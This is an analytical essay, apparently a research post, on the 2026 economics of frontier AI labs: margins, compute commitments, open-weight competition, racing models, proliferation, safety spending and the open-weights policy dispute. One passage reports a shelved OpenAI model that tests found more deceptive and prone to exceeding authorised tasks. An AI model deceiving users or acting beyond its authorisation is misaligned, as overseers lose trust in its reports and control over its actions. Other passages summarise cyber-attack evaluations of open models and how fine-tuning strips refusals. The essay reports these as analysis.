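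Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents a much higher margin, 85%, as an answer to the company's doubters. This can't be the margin on the whole business after all compute costs, because at 85%, second-quarter revenue would allow only $1.7 billion of costs, less than a third of the compute bill. The figure must leave out most of that bill, presumably the part spent on training and research, or cover only some of the company's sales. It may be a fair measure of what Anthropic earns on each paid request, but it is little help in judging whether the company can recover the cost of developing its models.

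Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the quarter before, and it made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company said it had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and had taken a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, close to the forecast in SemiAnalysis's title.

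The accounts contain one direct sign of price competition. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. That is small compared with the $5.4 billion rise in sales, but it matters more for the margin. Nolan puts the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge, at 15%, down from 19%, and attributes the fall largely to the expensive compute. If Anthropic had collected the extra $600 million with the same costs, the margin would have been about 18%. Lower prices could therefore explain much of the fall, although customers would probably have bought somewhat less at the old prices.

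*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. We would expect this if a model can command a good price only until competitors catch up, and it means that one disappointing release can quickly hurt sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the third-quarter slowdown mainly to a decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. It says that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If this explanation is right, the pressure came from another expensive closed model.

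### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is private, so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes revenue growth of nearly 50% in three months to newer models and business products. The adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to investor documents summarised in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

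| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts everything cloud companies collect when they sell its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both used the same method. This accounting difference can't explain the gap between a modest adjusted profit and a loss bigger than revenue.

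The operating loss doesn't show whether OpenAI sells below cost. It has been shrinking relative to sales, even though the company cut several prices during the quarter. But revenue then stopped growing, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash over the year.

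Annualized revenue is a loose measure. OpenAI's figure combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two flat months are also a short period. Still, people familiar with the business partly blamed the flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which fits the evidence from Anthropic. One prominent tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.2 for coding. Forlini also mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was gaining customers and that Amazon had just released its first open model, Ergo, though Ergo came too late to have affected November's sales.

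Sales at both companies seem to have followed the quality of their newest models. That supports SemiAnalysis's view that customers will pay extra for the best model. It also supports Evans, because the lead changed hands within months and neither lab could count on its customers to wait for it to catch up.

### Spending promised years ahead

The labs have made spending commitments that run much longer than any model's lead. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due in the first year, which ends in September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The first year's payments slightly exceed a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

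After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. In its profitable second quarter, Anthropic took in about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $240 billion a year, three and a half times its current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks the company can pay easily if its growth continues but could struggle if demand for Claude Code is close to its limit.

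Anthropic can't easily get out of these contracts. Tully examined seven of them, which totaled $630 billion in the October filing, and found that 70% of that amount was non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers are much less committed, since most of its revenue comes from charges for the tokens they use. So far they have increased their spending. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier, including any who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total. But that measures how fast they adopted the product in a year when Anthropic often had the best coding model, and they could still cut back.

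OpenAI has less room than Anthropic for revenue to fall short. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, reports that OpenAI has compute commitments of about $750 billion through the end of the decade, 15 times its annualized revenue. Anthropic's commitments due by the end of 2030 are between six and seven times its annualized revenue. Both companies have enough money available to give them time to adjust. OpenAI held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, before it raised more by selling shares.

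Contracts of this kind would also make a price war worse. A lab that has to pay for its chips whether it uses them or not saves almost nothing by turning a customer away, so it would gain from selling spare capacity at prices far below the usual serving cost. Spare capacity seemed scarce in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for more compute at short notice. The danger would come if the labs' new data centres opened after demand had slowed.

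## What thinner margins would do to racing, proliferation and safety spending

If the labs' margins shrank, investors would take the first losses. Margins also affect how often a lab releases models, how long it can afford to test them and how much it would lose by agreeing to slow down. The open-weight models that put pressure on margins also let people get capabilities that a closed lab can withhold.

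### Racing

A lab that earns a margin only on its newest model must keep releasing models or lose its income. Anthropic is close to that position, since most of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus presents "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces better AI, as the core business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Companies have legal reasons to state risks strongly in a prospectus, but the plan matches what Anthropic is doing. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that by August Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own coding tool.

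The opposite argument is that commoditization makes the race less worth winning, because if rivals copy every advance within months, being first earns less and investors have less reason to fund the attempt. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept a version of this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, arguing that companies have less reason to cut safety for speed where the first to market gains little. They add that AI may be a perpetual race in which companies hurry simply to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them are small.

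*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both forces in a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

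Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level only by dropping to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team is content to lose as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is the same as saying that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

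s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Halving the lead raises the risk to 90%, halving e lowers it to 60%, and halving both leaves it at 80%. Commoditization plausibly shrinks both, since a shorter imitation lag narrows the lead and thinner margins reduce e, the amount a team loses when a rival wins. Whether the risk rises or falls in this model depends on which of the two shrinks by the larger proportion.

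It is more definite about the number of competitors. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, e is 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth. Knowledge makes matters worse. With two teams, the average risk of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once everybody's capability is public, and AI labs publish test scores with almost every release. (There is an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger.)

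The AI market doesn't fit several of these assumptions. The model assumes one race with one winner, whose precautions are the only ones that matter. In practice, labs release models every few months, several labs earn money at once, and a carelessly built model can do harm even if its lab is in third place. Thinner margins also don't necessarily lower e. Anthropic can't cancel much of its committed compute spending, so losing could be ruinous even if winning were no longer very profitable.

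Investors had done little to slow the labs by the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total fundraising at $141 billion, and OpenAI still had plenty of cash despite its losses.

### Proliferation

A falling price brings an ability within reach of more people, including some who will misuse it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this need not cost the leaders their lead. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on training computation:

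p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h gives the amount of computation the money buys, and f_a gives the performance a developer gets from that computation. Better chips raise f_h, and better methods raise f_a. These improvements have an access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also have a performance effect, meaning that the same budget buys a better model each year. The biggest spenders therefore move ahead while everyone else reaches the level of performance those spenders recently had.

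The leaders lose this advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy two decades ago, and a more accurate one is now worth almost nothing extra. Translation looks much closer to its ceiling than coding does, and OpenRouter's customers choose the least capable models for it.

Pilz and colleagues point out that after the leaders discover a dangerous ability, some time passes before it becomes available elsewhere. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by having the best models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field, because in biology even a much better model may not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design.

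Publishing a model's weights gives others its capabilities sooner, because they don't have to pay for the training. Publication also can't be undone. The maker of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals with the same kind of cheap fine-tuning that impressed Sernau in 2023.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as a US model from the previous December. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its hacking ability matched that of a model from February, only four months older.

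Kimi K3 followed a month later. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined it together in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI reported that K3 scored 32%, more than GLM-5.2, on a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In a long, multi-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The agencies judged that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. Its safeguards did not block such use, and Moonshot was due to publish the weights four days later, as Park (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*.

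K3 therefore rivalled the US labs much more closely in ordinary work than in hacking. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Distillation could explain some of the difference, since a copier gets only the answers the stronger model gives, and labs try to stop their models from helping with attacks. But the gap in hacking has narrowed too. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and the institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported. A better model makes a small company with poor defences safer only if the company uses it to protect itself.

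Developers can make a model less dangerous before they publish it. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) describes how Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because the user has to teach the model something it never learned. A determined user may still manage it, since teaching a model one narrow skill was already cheap in 2023.

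Open weights also have considerable benefits. A hospital or a small company can run a capable model on its own machines without sending its data to a lab or paying a lab's prices. Power over the technology is less concentrated if a few companies can't decide who uses it and for what. Safety researchers outside the labs depend on open models because they need to inspect and modify them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

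### Safety spending

Safety costs a lab money. Askell and colleagues list testing, research and more careful selection of training data, as well as the sales a company loses by releasing a product late or not building it. The lab has to cover these costs from its margin or its investors' money. Anthropic's operating margin doesn't show how much it already spends on safety, because the margin is what remains after the company has paid for research of every kind.

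A delay costs proportionally more when rivals are close behind. The hypothetical lab from earlier earns $200 million a month until an equal rival arrives. Holding its model back for one more month of testing costs it a quarter of its high-margin earnings if the rival is four months away, but only a twelfth if the rival is a year away. This assumes that the rival's arrival date is fixed, as it is for a lab doing its own research. A rival waiting to distil the new model can't begin until the model is released, so a delay holds it up too. Closed competitors may therefore raise the cost of delay more than copiers do.

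In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that critics cited this decision in November. In September, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

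There is no good evidence that falling prices influenced either decision, though the first may look like a lab giving in to competition and the second like a lab resisting it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's later position is that it will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that any wider slowdown has to cover the whole industry. That position reflects a worry about being overtaken, which a lab could have whatever its margins. OpenAI's decision doesn't fit a simple link between margins and caution either, since the company was losing more than its entire revenue at the time and could wait only because investors had given it the cash.

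The two decisions also concern different kinds of safety. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and customers would have noticed. A promise to stop development mainly protects people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues would expect a market to reward the first kind of safety more than the second. They argue that buyers pay more for a safer product if they can tell it is safer and would suffer the harm themselves. With AI, buyers often can't tell, because even developers struggle to measure how risky a model is. Much of the harm would also fall on third parties, so it affects neither the buyer's choice nor the seller's income. Askell and colleagues think other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, avoid a race to the bottom mostly because regulation and liability make companies pay for the damage.

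Buyers' behaviour in 2026 fits this fairly well. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance had made Chinese open-weight models popular across the US economy, and that the models' security properties can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic's business customers kept paying premium prices despite complaints about its restrictions. But Anthropic's models also topped most rankings, so this is weak evidence of how much those customers value safety alone.

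Labs have one incentive for safety that doesn't depend on buyers. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could hurt it even if its own models were not to blame (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That gives each lab a reason to want the others to be careful, but a much weaker reason to spend on its own safety, because it bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its competitors.

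### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political fight within days. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reported that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make the model. The administration considered measures against Chinese labs, and OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios observed that closed labs would gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and quoted critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, who warned of regulatory capture, in which rules protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

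On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and argued that open weights strengthen competition, lower costs and let many researchers look for weaknesses. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern.

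The signatories had commercial interests too. Most of them buy AI models or supply the people who run them, and would gain if the price of a model fell to its serving cost. AI News noted that Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more computing equipment and services when more companies can run their own models, whoever made them. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observed that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is slightly overstated, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure and Meta had just released a closed model of its own.

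Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three big names missing from the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that banning US companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban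 On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

Masnick exaggerates, but the policies would help Anthropic commercially. Controls on chips and distillation would both lengthen the imitation lag, so Anthropic could charge high prices for longer. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too, but a lab that gives its model away has less sales revenue to pay for them. Amodei could still be right about the risks. A lab that sincerely feared misuse would ask for much the same policies as one that feared only competition, so the lobbying is poor evidence of either motive.

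The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. The letter relies mainly on cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. Both could be right about their own case. The government tests of K3 described above covered only hacking, not biology.

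By November, the House Homeland Security Committee had recommended building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, as well as punishing illicit extraction from US models. A good American open-weight model would remove some of the security worries, but it would reduce the frontier labs' margins just as Chinese ones do.

### An agreed slowdown

The day after Amodei's post, employees of the frontier labs published a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and described their concern as strong competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research.

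Freely available models close to the frontier make such an agreement harder to keep. Suppose the leading closed labs stopped improving their models for nine months while open-weight developers, four to eight months behind, kept their usual pace. Before the pause ended, anyone would be able to download roughly what the labs were selling when it began. The labs would lose most of their pricing power but still owe their suppliers for chips, so their reason to leave the agreement would grow stronger each month. Askell and colleagues say one of the main conditions for cooperation between AI companies is that a company would lose little if others didn't reciprocate. Thin margins and long contracts increase that potential loss.

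Enforcement is also harder once people have downloaded a model. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. No government could have done that to a model already on thousands of private computers, whose owners can also keep training it.

The nine-month example probably overstates how fast the followers would catch up, because they learn partly from the leaders. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, the followers would have nothing new to distil. Training a model that goes beyond the frontier also takes a lot of computation, and Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the few organisations that can afford it would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. An agreement could therefore begin with a small group, as long as it included Chinese labs.

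Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China is possible, at least on biological weapons, because China would suffer from them too. Two steps in October suggested some shared concern. China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Both concern hacking, and neither commits a Chinese lab to developing its models more slowly.
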